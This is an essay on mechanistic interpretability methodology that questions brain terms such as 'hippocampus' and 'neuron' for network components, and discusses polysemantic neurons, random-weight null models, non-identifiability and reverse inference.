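In an invented example, a team studying a small language model finds an attention head that copies earlier words. When a story introduces "Captain Velloo" and later mentions "Captain" again, the head attends to the word that followed "Captain" the first time and raises the probability of "Velloo". The team publishes the result as *A hippocampus in a language model* and states in the abstract that the model's memory for events "resides in a single head".

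The finding holds up under the controls. The team uses made-up names, so the model can't rely on associations from its training data. The intact model predicts the repeated name 90% of the time. This falls to 35% when the team ablates the head, but only to 89% when the team ablates a random head from the same layer. A new set of prompts gives similar figures, and the same network with random weights does no copying. The head clearly contributes to copying, but other components can copy too, since the model still predicts the name 35% of the time without the head and would almost never guess a made-up name by chance.

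The comparison with the hippocampus is less complete:

| The hippocampus | The invented head | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A cue can bring back what occurred with it | A repeated word raises the probability of the word that followed it | Shared, and tested by ablation |
| New memories involve lasting changes in connections between cells | The weights stay fixed while the model runs | Known difference |
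| A memory can outlast the event by a long time | The head has nothing to copy once the earlier text is no longer in the input | Known difference |
| Damage impairs the forming of new memories | Nobody has tested whether the head matters when the name first appears | Not yet checked |
| A partial or reworded cue can be enough | The team tested only exact repetitions | Not yet checked |

The team rightly bases the comparison on a shared relation. The known differences between the head and the hippocampus would not matter if the team claimed only that the head uses a cue to retrieve something. But they are almost enough to reject a claim about memory of events, because forming a lasting record is a large part of what the hippocampus is known for.

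The team also reports that the model can still name the capital of France after the ablation, and compares the model to patients with hippocampal damage who keep many of their old memories. This result gives the comparison little support, because anyone who knew only that the head copies words from earlier in the text would have expected it too, since "Paris" did not appear there.

A better test is to ablate the head at different points in the text. If the head does the job of the hippocampus, it should matter when the name first appears, because that is when a memory would form. The plain description implies that it matters only when "Captain" appears for the second time and there is something to copy. When the team ablates the head only at the first mention, accuracy stays at 90%. When they ablate it only at the second mention, accuracy falls to 35%. These results fit the plain description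 and contradict the prediction from the hippocampus comparison.

A defender could reply that the hippocampus also helps retrieve memories, and that the head resembles it only in that respect. That claim is fair, but it is much narrower than the title's, and "retrieves a word by means of a cue" already covers it. The defender could still test reworded cues, such as "the ship's commander" instead of "Captain" in the story. If the head still retrieved "Velloo", it would not be a simple copier, and the comparison with memory would be somewhat stronger.

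If the team drops the name and writes that one head "raises the probability of the word that followed the current word earlier in the text", every experiment and number stays in the paper. The description is also more informative, because a reader can use it to predict what the head will do with a new text. The paper loses the suggestion that the head forms memories, which the timing test contradicted. It also loses a connection to research on human memory that was useful because it prompted the timing test. The team can keep that connection by explaining in a sentence why they ran the test. If they want a short name, they can use "copying head".

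### Objections

Much of the vocabulary of science began as metaphor, so a metaphorical origin is no objection to a word. Physicists borrowed the term "current" from water, and the comparison holds up because electricity and water follow equations of the same form. The voltage difference along a wire equals the current times a resistance (Δ*v* = *iR*), and the pressure difference along a pipe equals the flow rate times a constant (Δ*p* = *V̇k*). The success of such terms does not show that a new metaphor deserves the same trust. Physicists can define and measure current without mentioning water, whereas the invented team had no definition of "hippocampus" that applied to a network. The successful cases are also a biased sample, because people tend to forget the metaphors that failed.

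Technical terms sometimes shed misleading associations as knowledge advances, but not as a rule, though Floridi and Nobre are optimistic that they will. Lipton and Steinhardt give the example of "deconvolution", which originally meant reversing a mathematical operation called convolution. Deep learning researchers began to use it for a different operation, and readers now have to work out which operation is meant. One paper used the phrase "upconvolution (deconvolution)" to try to make this clear.

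Another defence of brain terms is that they are convenient shorthand. Researchers do need short names, because they can't repeat a twenty-word description in every sentence, and a label such as "head 5.6" is hard to remember and means nothing in another model. But the names don't have to come from the brain: "copying head" is shorter than "hippocampus head" and more accurate. The defence is stronger for terms that specialists already share and understand in a limited sense, though a paper's readers may include journalists and policymakers who don't know those limits.

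The best defence of brain terms is that an analogy can guide research long before anyone has proved it. In 1860, James Clerk Maxwell treated a gas as a collection of small, hard, perfectly elastic spheres without knowing that gases were like that. He worked out how such spheres would behave so that others could compare the results with real gases, and he considered in advance what it would mean if experiments disagreed. If he had waited for proof of the analogy, he would have had nothing to test. Interpretability researchers draw openly on neuroscience, as Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe, and it would be wasteful to forbid them a comparison until they had confirmed it.

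Even a comparison that fails can be useful. Niels Bohr's model of the atom worked well for hydrogen, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when physicists applied it to atoms with more than one electron, the properties they hadn't yet checked turned out to differ from those of real atoms. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as tuning forks and searched the light they emit for the patterns of a vibrating instrument. Quantum theory later explained the light in an entirely different way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the analogy both guided and limited the search, and a misleading analogy can do more harm if it becomes entrenched and researchers keep producing data that fit it.

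Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, see a milder version of this risk in AI. They analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that anthropomorphic terms are becoming more common in work on language models. They accept that the assumptions behind these terms are often useful, but argue that they can keep researchers from exploring alternatives. One such assumption is that models should be evaluated with tests designed for people. By the same reasoning, a team that has named a head after the hippocampus may keep looking for memory in it and never ask what else it does.

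An unproved analogy can be a good reason to run an experiment, but it is not yet a reason to believe the result it predicts, and readers usually take a title to state a result. Lipton and Steinhardt praise the paper that introduced dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units, for keeping its long speculation about a connection with sexual reproduction in a section labelled "Motivation". The team with the copying head could put the hippocampus comparison in a similar section and say there which result would make them abandon it.

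## The word "neuron"

"Neuron," the oldest brain term in AI, originally referred to actual brain cells. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, a theory of how networks of nerve cells could carry out logical reasoning. In their model, a cell is either on or off. It switches on if enough of its excitatory inputs and none of its inhibitory inputs were on a moment earlier. A cell with two excitatory inputs computes "and" if its threshold is two, and "or" if its threshold is one.

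Engineers later replaced the count of active inputs with a weighted sum, so that training could adjust the weights, and the on-off step with other curves. This gives the formula for a simple feedforward unit, *a* = *f*(*w*·*x* + *b*), where *f* is nonlinear. McCulloch and Pitts's "and" cell is the case where both weights are 1, *b* is −2, and *f* returns 1 for a total of zero or more and 0 otherwise.

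A biological neuron communicates by spikes, brief electrical pulses of roughly equal size, so much of the information lies in how often and when they occur. Its dendrites, the branches that receive input, do some nonlinear processing before signals reach the cell body. Its connections keep changing with use. A feedforward unit, which has no spikes or dendrites, computes one number for each token, keeps nothing from the previous token, and has fixed weights after training. Most biological neurons either excite or inhibit the cells they connect to, whereas one unit can raise some numbers in the residual stream and lower others.

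David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured part of this difference in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021). They trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer simulation of one pyramidal cell, a common type of cell in the cortex. A network needed five to eight layers to predict the cell's output to the millisecond from the same input spikes. When the team removed NMDA receptors from the simulation, one hidden layer was enough. The number of layers is only a rough measure of the cell's complexity, because the target was a simulation and another kind of network might need fewer layers.

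Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, cite this work for the estimate that it can take 1,000 artificial neurons to simulate one biological neuron. They think this probably explains why nobody has managed to simulate the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. But at that rate, simulating all 302 would take about 300,000 artificial neurons, few by the standards of current language models, so a lack of measurements from the worm's cells seems a likelier obstacle.

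### One word, several objects

Researchers do not all use "neuron" for the same part of a network. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses it for a feedforward unit. The study examined an open Qwen model, whose units do not fit the simple formula. Each unit computes two weighted sums, passes one through a curve, and multiplies the results: *a* = *f*(*g*·*x*) × (*u*·*x*). The first factor acts as a gate, because when it is near zero, the activation is too. When the gate is open, the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and a negative activation makes the unit subtract its output vector from the residual stream instead of adding it. Some researchers therefore describe the two signs, or "poles", of a neuron separately.

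Others use the word for a single coordinate of the vector that one layer passes to the next. Nadir Durrani and colleagues used it this way in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), where they looked for linguistic information in these coordinates. In GPT-2 small, "neuron 500 in layer 5" could therefore mean one of 3,072 feedforward units or one of 768 residual-stream coordinates. Residual-stream coordinate 500 after layer 6 is its value after layer 5 plus whatever layer 6 added, while feedforward unit 500 in layer 6 has no special connection to unit 500 in layer 5. When a paper names neurons after a behaviour or a type of brain cell, readers have to check which of the two kinds they are.

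A finding about one kind of neuron may not hold for the other. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that the residual stream has to compress a lot of information, while the feedforward units (which engineers also call MLP neurons) probably do not. In GPT-2 small, for example, all 36,864 feedforward units write to a stream only 768 numbers wide, so the stream is under more pressure to compress. Linsefors presents this view as a belief and gives reasons for it, including that compression everywhere would create too much interference.

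### When a coordinate means nothing in particular

Suppose a model's residual stream had only two coordinates. The first records whether a noun is plural, and the second whether it names an animal. Now rotate every vector by about 37 degrees, which turns (*x*, *y*) into (0.8*x* − 0.6*y*, 0.6*x* + 0.8*y*):

| Word | Original vector | Rotated vector |
|---|---|---|
| chairs | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| dog | (0, 1) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
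| dogs | (1, 1) | (0.2, 1.4) |

In the original model, a later component can detect plural nouns with the weights (1, 0), which give 1 for "chairs" and "dogs" and 0 for "dog". If we rotate these weights too, they become (0.8, 0.6). The component then computes 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 1.4 = 1 for "dogs" and 0.8 × −0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0 for "dog". These results match the original ones, so the two models would produce the same text. But a researcher who examined them one coordinate at a time would find a "plural neuron" in the first model and a neuron that responds to both "chairs" and "dog" in the second.

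The rotation affects the result once the model applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate. For example, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero leaves the original vector for "dog", (0, 1), unchanged, so the plural reading stays at 0. The same function turns the rotated vector (−0.6, 0.8) into (0, 0.8), and the reading becomes 0.48, as if "dog" were about half plural. Feedforward units apply such a function to each number separately, so their coordinates are part of how the model computes. The residual stream mostly passes through additions and weighted sums, which work equally well in any rotation. Training can still favour some of its coordinates, because common training algorithms scale their adjustments separately for each weight, but a researcher has to show that this has happened.

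Solinsky and Pakhomov use a three-dimensional version of this argument to explain why single neurons often respond to a strange mixture of things. In their example, the image classifier ResNet50, one neuron responded to lipstick and wild boars, and another to hedge mazes and toy-sized terriers. They acknowledge that nonlinear functions "somewhat" concentrate meaning in individual neurons. The ResNet50 neurons come after a nonlinear function, so a free choice of coordinates cannot fully account for their mixed responses.

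### Cats, cars and dogs

A neuron that responds to unrelated things is called polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives a stricter definition, which requires that two distinct concepts each produce a large activation and that intervening on those activations change the model's behaviour for both concepts. The definition does not specify when two concepts count as distinct, and much of the dispute about neurons depends on that question.

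The best-known polysemantic neuron is unit 4e:55 in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier. It responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers explained such cases by superposition, the idea that a network could represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across several of them. This could work because a space with many dimensions has far more nearly perpendicular directions than coordinates. Concepts that rarely occur together would interfere little, but each neuron would help represent many unrelated concepts.

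On this view, researchers have to untangle a network before studying it, which is why SAEs became popular. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". The median neuron in its small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Anthropic researchers still held this view in August 2026, when *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) described neurons as polysemantic and superposition as an obstacle to reading a model's weights.

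Two months later, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that the field had misread its main examples, including one he had helped publish. The essay, which he calls a working hypothesis, starts with InceptionV1, where researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. Cammarata attributes this partly to weak tools and partly to design flaws that kept the model's deep layers from learning well. In a model of the same size, trained on the same data but with later design improvements, he finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

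Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks combine unrelated concepts in one neuron when they run short of neurons, the smallest versions should combine the least related concepts. Instead, he found that neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each kind. This is better evidence against superposition in these networks than any single reinterpreted neuron, although it depends on his judgement of what is easy to interpret.

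Cammarata now says the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. The journalist 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes how Cammarata's team reached this conclusion. The old method generated pictures that activated the neuron as strongly as possible, and these tended to include whiskers and fur because the training set contained so many cats and dogs. The team restricted the method to activation patterns that real images produce, and also looked at what drives the neuron negative. Pointed fox faces, flames and V-shaped jets of water from fireboats activated it, while round faces, balls and wheels drove it negative.

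With enough ingenuity, people can find something in common between almost any two objects, so it isn't enough that "V shape" covers both cats and cars. The flames and fireboats are more persuasive because nobody would have predicted them from "cats and cars". A further test would be to run the model on photographs of cats and cars in which no V is visible. If the neuron still responded strongly, the V-shape account would be wrong or incomplete.

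The other example is a circuit in which information about cars appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah had interpreted this as the network storing the car information among unrelated neurons, for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the later layers uses that combination as input. According to 高, tracing and ablation experiments suggested that the "dog" neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, which helps in recognising both cars and dogs.

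### Neurons in language models

Cammarata's estimates for language models are more tentative. From preliminary audits of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one accepts as a single thing. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The models, tools and criteria all differed, so the increase does not measure how much more interpretable networks have become.

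The definition of one job is especially flexible because a neuron can gain new uses that branch off from old ones, a process Cammarata calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but enough of them could connect almost anything. Researchers can test this account by saving copies of a model during training and checking whether the neuron responds to "diy" before "do it yourself". Cammarata says he has seen neurons grow this way wherever he has looked.

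*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% are compatible, because describing each neuron separately would still leave most of what neurons do together unexplained.

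Goodfire followed the essay with measurements. Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, studied a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router chooses a few of many feedforward blocks for each token. When they ablated the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen blocks, the model's loss, which measures how poorly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. They then traced what drives each neuron and which later neurons use its output. Most neurons had either a single role or one role with far more causal effect than the others, though some were polysemantic, with no dominant role.

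An AI agent wrote a description of each neuron. Using only the description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This task is fairly easy, since a description as vague as "American places" might do quite well for a neuron that responds to "Colorado". The team also replaced strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, where 100% is the most that such a replacement could undo. In the most demanding test, a model used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be unlikely if the descriptions were merely plausible.

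The sparsity result is weaker than it first appears. The group inneratom-ai (2026) notes in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that Tigges and colleagues left one block untouched, and the model uses that block for every token. With the block included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if all neurons are ranked together. The group also tested 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needs for a token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A researcher who wants to explain one prediction may therefore have more neurons to read in a larger model, even if each neuron is clear.

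In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work done as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output, not only at what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron makes the word "John" more likely, which is right in both cases because the tool is called John the Ripper. An earlier automated description of when the neuron activates did not mention "John".

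In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. They explain that a neuron always adds the same vector, scaled by its activation, so one would expect its contribution to vary less than its inputs do. The result covers only what a neuron contributes, and a neuron can pass this test while still responding to many unrelated inputs. The "John" neuron arguably contributes a word rather than a concept, since the tool and the evangelist share only a name.

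They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent related concepts. In the second part of their study, individual neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did, so a neuron can be useful for detection and steering without having a perfectly clean meaning.

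### Does the evidence depend on brain cells?

Solinsky and Pakhomov argue that the analogy with biological neurons, which are real objects that scientists can measure and manipulate, "proved a hindrance". They think researchers wrongly assumed that artificial neurons are distinct objects in the same sense, and so expected each position in a vector to mean something by itself. They also point out that spikes are more complex than a single number and that brain cells learn in more varied ways than artificial networks do.

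They are right that the resemblance to a brain cell is no reason to expect a unit to have one meaning, but a feedforward unit does not need dendrites or spikes to have a job that researchers can describe. The best reason to treat it as a distinct part of the network is that the nonlinear function acts on it alone. McDermott's renaming test clearly shows that the word "neuron" isn't needed here. Tigges and colleagues could have written "feedforward unit" throughout, run the same ablations and reported the same numbers. Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron would be just as easy to understand as "unit 2760 in layer 28".

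Solinsky and Pakhomov's own experiments don't depend on biology either. They trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and looked for features that represent grammatical number. When they removed the plural features from a plural subject such as "men", the model produced singular verbs, and the reverse intervention also worked. The singular features had less effect, which suggests that the model marks plurals and treats singular as the default. They found similar results in two larger models. These experiments show that SAE features are a good way to study grammatical number, but they don't rule out using neurons to study it.

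Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feedforward neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAE features do, and that about a hundred neurons are enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. Researchers can settle whether neurons or SAE features give the better description by comparing how well each predicts the effects of new interventions and how much each leaves out, but a resemblance to the cortex would not be evidence for either.

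It is harder to say whether the metaphor held the field back. It may have encouraged researchers to look for meaning in single units, but if Cammarata is right, that was a sensible place to look and they gave up too early. The word is most likely to mislead when researchers apply it to coordinates of the residual stream. Those coordinates have no nonlinear function of their own, and they could be rotated into a different set without changing the model's output, so calling one a neuron suggests a separate working part that may not exist.

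## The dead salmon and the untrained network

Hyman's maxim, that one should establish an effect before explaining it, applies to methods as well as findings. Before researchers name a mechanism, they should check that their method would find nothing in a system without it. Neuroscience has a famous example of a method that failed this check.

For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person must have been feeling. They compared the scanner's signal during the photographs with its signal during rest in each of 8,064 voxels, the small blocks into which a scan divides the tissue. The signal differed significantly in sixteen voxels, several of which formed a cluster inside the salmon's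 brain cavity.

The significance threshold was 0.001, so a voxel with no real signal had a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. With 8,064 voxels, the expected number of false positives was about eight. If the voxels were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁶⁴, or more than 99.9%. The salmon had twice the expected number, but its voxels were not independent. The analysis blurred the signal across neighbouring voxels, which makes false positives cluster. It also didn't allow for the similarity of each voxel's signal from one moment to the next, which can produce more false positives.

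This is the problem of multiple comparisons, and statisticians have several corrections for it. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests, which here would lower a threshold of 0.05 to about 0.000006. Bennett's team used two less strict corrections, and no active voxels remained, even at relaxed thresholds. Most brain-imaging studies already included such corrections. In the full paper on the salmon, Bennett and colleagues counted 490 studies published in five journals in 2008, of which 347 (71%) had made them.

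Interpretability researchers often run even more tests. If a researcher tested each of the 36,864 feedforward units in GPT-2 small for a correlation with sarcasm at the 0.001 threshold, about 37 would pass even if none were related to sarcasm. Testing those 37 again on new prompts would eliminate nearly all of them.

### A network that has learned nothing

The obvious counterpart of the salmon is a neural network of the same design with random weights, which serves as a null model, a comparison system known to lack the mechanism in question. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), researchers gave random weights to BERT, an older language model from Google, and ran it on 300 film reviews from IMDb. They averaged each layer's activations over each review and looked for directions that correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. Several correlations had p-values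 below the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers had deliberately left out a correction for multiple comparisons, which they expected would remove these results.

Probes trained on the random network's activations also predicted the sentiment of unseen reviews with better than chance accuracy. A random network gives each word a meaningless vector, but it always gives the same word the same vector. Reviews that contain "awful" therefore have something in common, and a probe can learn that they tend to be negative. Correcting for multiple comparisons does not explain away the result, because the probes are using real information from the words, even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

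Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can produce similar results. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models of several sizes and on copies with random weights. A language model described each sampled feature based on texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether marked words in example texts activated the feature. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random versions. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

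Random networks may do so well because they preserve sparse structure in their inputs. If each input vector *x* is a combination of a few active features, then *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is mostly zeros and the columns of *D* are the features' directions. A layer that multiplies *x* by random weights *W* produces *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. The same few features are active in new directions, and an SAE can find them there. Real layers also contain nonlinear functions, but in small simulations, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks preserve this sparse structure and may even strengthen it.

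Heap and colleagues found differences between the SAE features of trained and random networks, and they do not conclude that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. In the random networks, features in every layer tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens. In the trained networks, features in later layers were less tied to particular tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, but the description scores did not reflect this difference. The scores of trained and random networks also differed more in the smaller models. In earlier research on models trained on chess games, SAEs extracted meaningful structure much better from trained networks than from random ones.

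Methods that intervene in a network have the same problem. In circuit discovery, researchers look for a small set of components that can reproduce a behaviour with everything else ablated. In causal abstraction, they start with a simple algorithm and match its variables to parts of the network's activations. They replace those activations with ones from another input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes exhaustive searches by Méloux and colleagues that found many incompatible explanations for small networks, even random ones. It also cites a proof by Denis Sutter and colleagues that existing causal abstraction methods can, in general, produce explanations for random networks. If the rules for matching an algorithm to activations are flexible enough, the structure researchers find can come from the matching rather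 than the network.

### How much of the effect is left?

*Dead Salmons* proposes running the same analysis on many randomised networks and comparing their scores with the trained network's. If *k* out of *B* random networks score at least as high as the trained one, the *p*-value is (1 + *k*)/(*B* + 1). With 100 random networks, the trained network has to score higher than at least 96 of them for *p* to be below 0.05.

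The team tried this on three kinds of probe. Sentiment probes, trained and tested on 1,000 sentences, did far better than chance at every layer of the trained BERT, but no layer did significantly better than 100 random networks. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment in training, because its later layers had a growing advantage over the random networks, which a larger sample might have confirmed.

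For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers remained significantly better than the random networks, and the effects were much smaller than in the comparison with guessing.

The last test measured how well a probe of a small Pythia model could predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name. The team kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. A probe of the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and a probe after the random layers explained about 38%. Probes did better on the trained layers than on the random ones, by about 25 standard deviations by the final layer. The trained layers add some information about geography, but a probe of a late layer would also pick up much that was already in the word vectors.

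The comparison between a random network and a dead salmon is imperfect. The salmon's brain contained no information about the photographs, so every active voxel was an error. A random network does contain information about its input, so a probe that finds it has not made an error. Dead Salmons accepts this, saying that BERT's other layers should not be taken to lack information about parts of speech, since much of it is present in the word vectors and survives random layers. A comparison with random networks measures how much more the trained network offers, not how much information it contains.

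Random weights are also only one possible null model, and each kind answers a different question:

- Randomising every weight tests whether a result depends on training at all.
- Keeping the word vectors and randomising the layers tests whether the layers add anything. The word vectors are themselves a product of training, so a result that fails this test may still be something the model learned.
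- Rotating the residual stream at random tests whether a result depends on its individual coordinates, as a claim about a "neuron" there should.
- Shuffling the labels tests whether a probe would also appear to succeed when there was nothing to predict.
- Partly trained copies of the model show when in training the result appears.

How researchers choose random weights can also matter. Heap and colleagues found that networks with random weights matching the scale of the trained ones resembled the trained network more than networks with Pythia's own starting weights did. A claim that features form clusters needs a different null model, one that destroys the clusters but keeps simpler patterns in the data.

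These checks usually take little computation, since several need at most one run of the model and the random networks don't have to be trained. Dead Salmons does not ask for them in exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses. A researcher therefore doesn't need a null model to look through a network for something that resembles a brain structure, but does need one before reporting that it is there.

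### When the measurement and the claim differ

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- Estimation error: the result depends on the sample, the random seed or the settings, or the researchers have not corrected for multiple comparisons. A probe restricted to a few neurons, for example, may select different ones on another sample.
- Misspecification: no explanation of the kind the researchers considered fits the network well.
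- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit the network equally well.
- Mismatch: the researchers measure one quantity and make a claim about another.

The random BERT example involved both estimation error and mismatch. Its correlations were probably flukes, but the probe's accuracy was real. That accuracy showed that one can predict sentiment from the activations, but it would be a mistake to report that the network computes sentiment. Collecting more reviews would make the measured accuracy more precise but would not make it better evidence for that claim. Brain terms are especially prone to mismatch because they often imply something that nobody has measured.

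Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that neuroscientists have faced the same mismatches. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. The rest carries the information but shows no sign of contributing to the decision.

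Interventions can also mislead. Temporarily silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the region recover their song. The sudden silencing disturbs other circuits that normally receive input from the region, so its immediate effect exaggerates how much singing depends on the region. Ablating an attention head in a language model can instead understate the head's importance, because later components sometimes partly compensate for its loss. Hu and colleagues therefore advise researchers to specify the operation they think a component performs, then predict which later quantities should change when they alter the component and which should not. Checking these predictions tests a claim about the component's role much better than measuring a drop in performance alone.

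### Several explanations for one network

Dead Salmons presents non-identifiability as the most fundamental failure and illustrates it with a tiny network whose input *X* is either 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Because either component alone would produce the same output, neither can be singled out as responsible for it.

A researcher using circuit discovery would set B to zero, find that the output still matches the input, and conclude that A is the circuit. Another could set A to zero and conclude with equal justification that B is the circuit. The two explanations are equally simple, so preferring the simpler one does not help. Someone who ablated one component at a time and looked for a change in the output might conclude that neither matters.

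Forcing a component to 1 when the input is 0 separates the explanations:

| | *X* = 0 | *X* = 1 | *X* = 0, A forced to 1 | *X* = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual output | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction if only A matters | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Prediction if only B matters | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Prediction if both matter | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three explanations predict the network's ordinary behaviour, but only the one that includes both components predicts what happens under every intervention.

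In a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates, and backup routes may operate only on some inputs. The team recommends that researchers report every candidate they can't rule out instead of choosing one. This matters for any claim that a function is localised, meaning that it belongs to particular components and not others. An experiment can measure exactly how ablating a component affects the network without showing that the function is located there.

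The team's argument is compatible with the view that a network really does implement one particular algorithm, whatever researchers can establish about it. Anyone who wants to find that algorithm still needs evidence that rules out the others.

### Reverse inference

Brain researchers can also misinterpret a real activation. They usually have people perform a task that involves some mental process and see which regions become active. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, examined the opposite step, inferring from a region's activity that the process is taking place, which he called reverse inference. In one of his examples, researchers found more activity in the striatum, a region associated with reward, when mother rats suckled their pups than when rats received cocaine. They concluded that suckling is more rewarding than cocaine, which would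 follow only if nothing but reward activated the striatum.

Poldrack used Bayes' rule to work out how much such an activation can tell us. His test case was Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe that neuroscientists associate with language. In a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons, the area was active in 166 of the 869 that involved language (19.1%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8.5%). Suppose that before seeing the scan, we think it equally likely that a task involves language (*L*) or does not. If the area is active (*A*), the probability becomes

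P(*L* | *A*) = P(*A* | *L*)P(*L*) / [P(*A* | *L*)P(*L*) + P(*A* | not *L*)P(not *L*)]

= (0.191 × 0.5) / (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) ≈ 0.69.

The activation raises the probability from 50% to 69%. The odds increase by a factor of about 2.3, which statisticians conventionally regard as weak evidence. If the probability started at 10%, it would rise only to about 20%. Poldrack got stronger evidence from a smaller region, a cube 4 mm wide, because fewer other processes activated it. The factor there was 4.5. Reverse inference can suggest hypotheses to test, so he didn't want researchers to abandon it, but he wanted them to consider how selective a region is before relying on the inference.

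Interpretability researchers take the same step when they name a component after the inputs that activate it most. Suppose a unit is active for 80% of song titles and 2% of other passages, in a collection where one passage in 1,000 is a song title. In a million passages, the unit would be active for 800 of the 1,000 titles and 19,980 of the 999,000 other passages, so only about 4% of the passages that activate it would be song titles. Yet if titles produce its strongest activations, a researcher who looks at the top 20 examples may see only titles.

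*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a real neuron of this kind, number 221 in BERT's final layer. "Neuron" here means one coordinate of the layer's output. In one collection of sentences, the sentences that activated it most strongly suggested that it represented song titles. In another collection, which had 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, the top sentences had nothing to do with song titles. According to the survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), the neurons examined showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

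The first label could still be right after a change of dataset, because a dataset with no song titles must have something else at the top. To find out, researchers would need to add song titles to the Wikipedia sentences and check whether they activated the neuron more than everything else. Even that would show only what the neuron responds to. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that top examples provide correlational, not causal, evidence about a component.

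A brain term can add another reverse inference. Suppose a team finds units that are active when a model processes grammatical sentences and calls them its "Broca's area". The name suggests that the units specialise in language, but the team has not checked what else activates them. The analogy with the brain is not evidence of specialisation either, because more than half of the experimental comparisons that activated the real Broca's area in Poldrack's database were unrelated to language.

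## Comparisons that led to tested predictions in vision and memory

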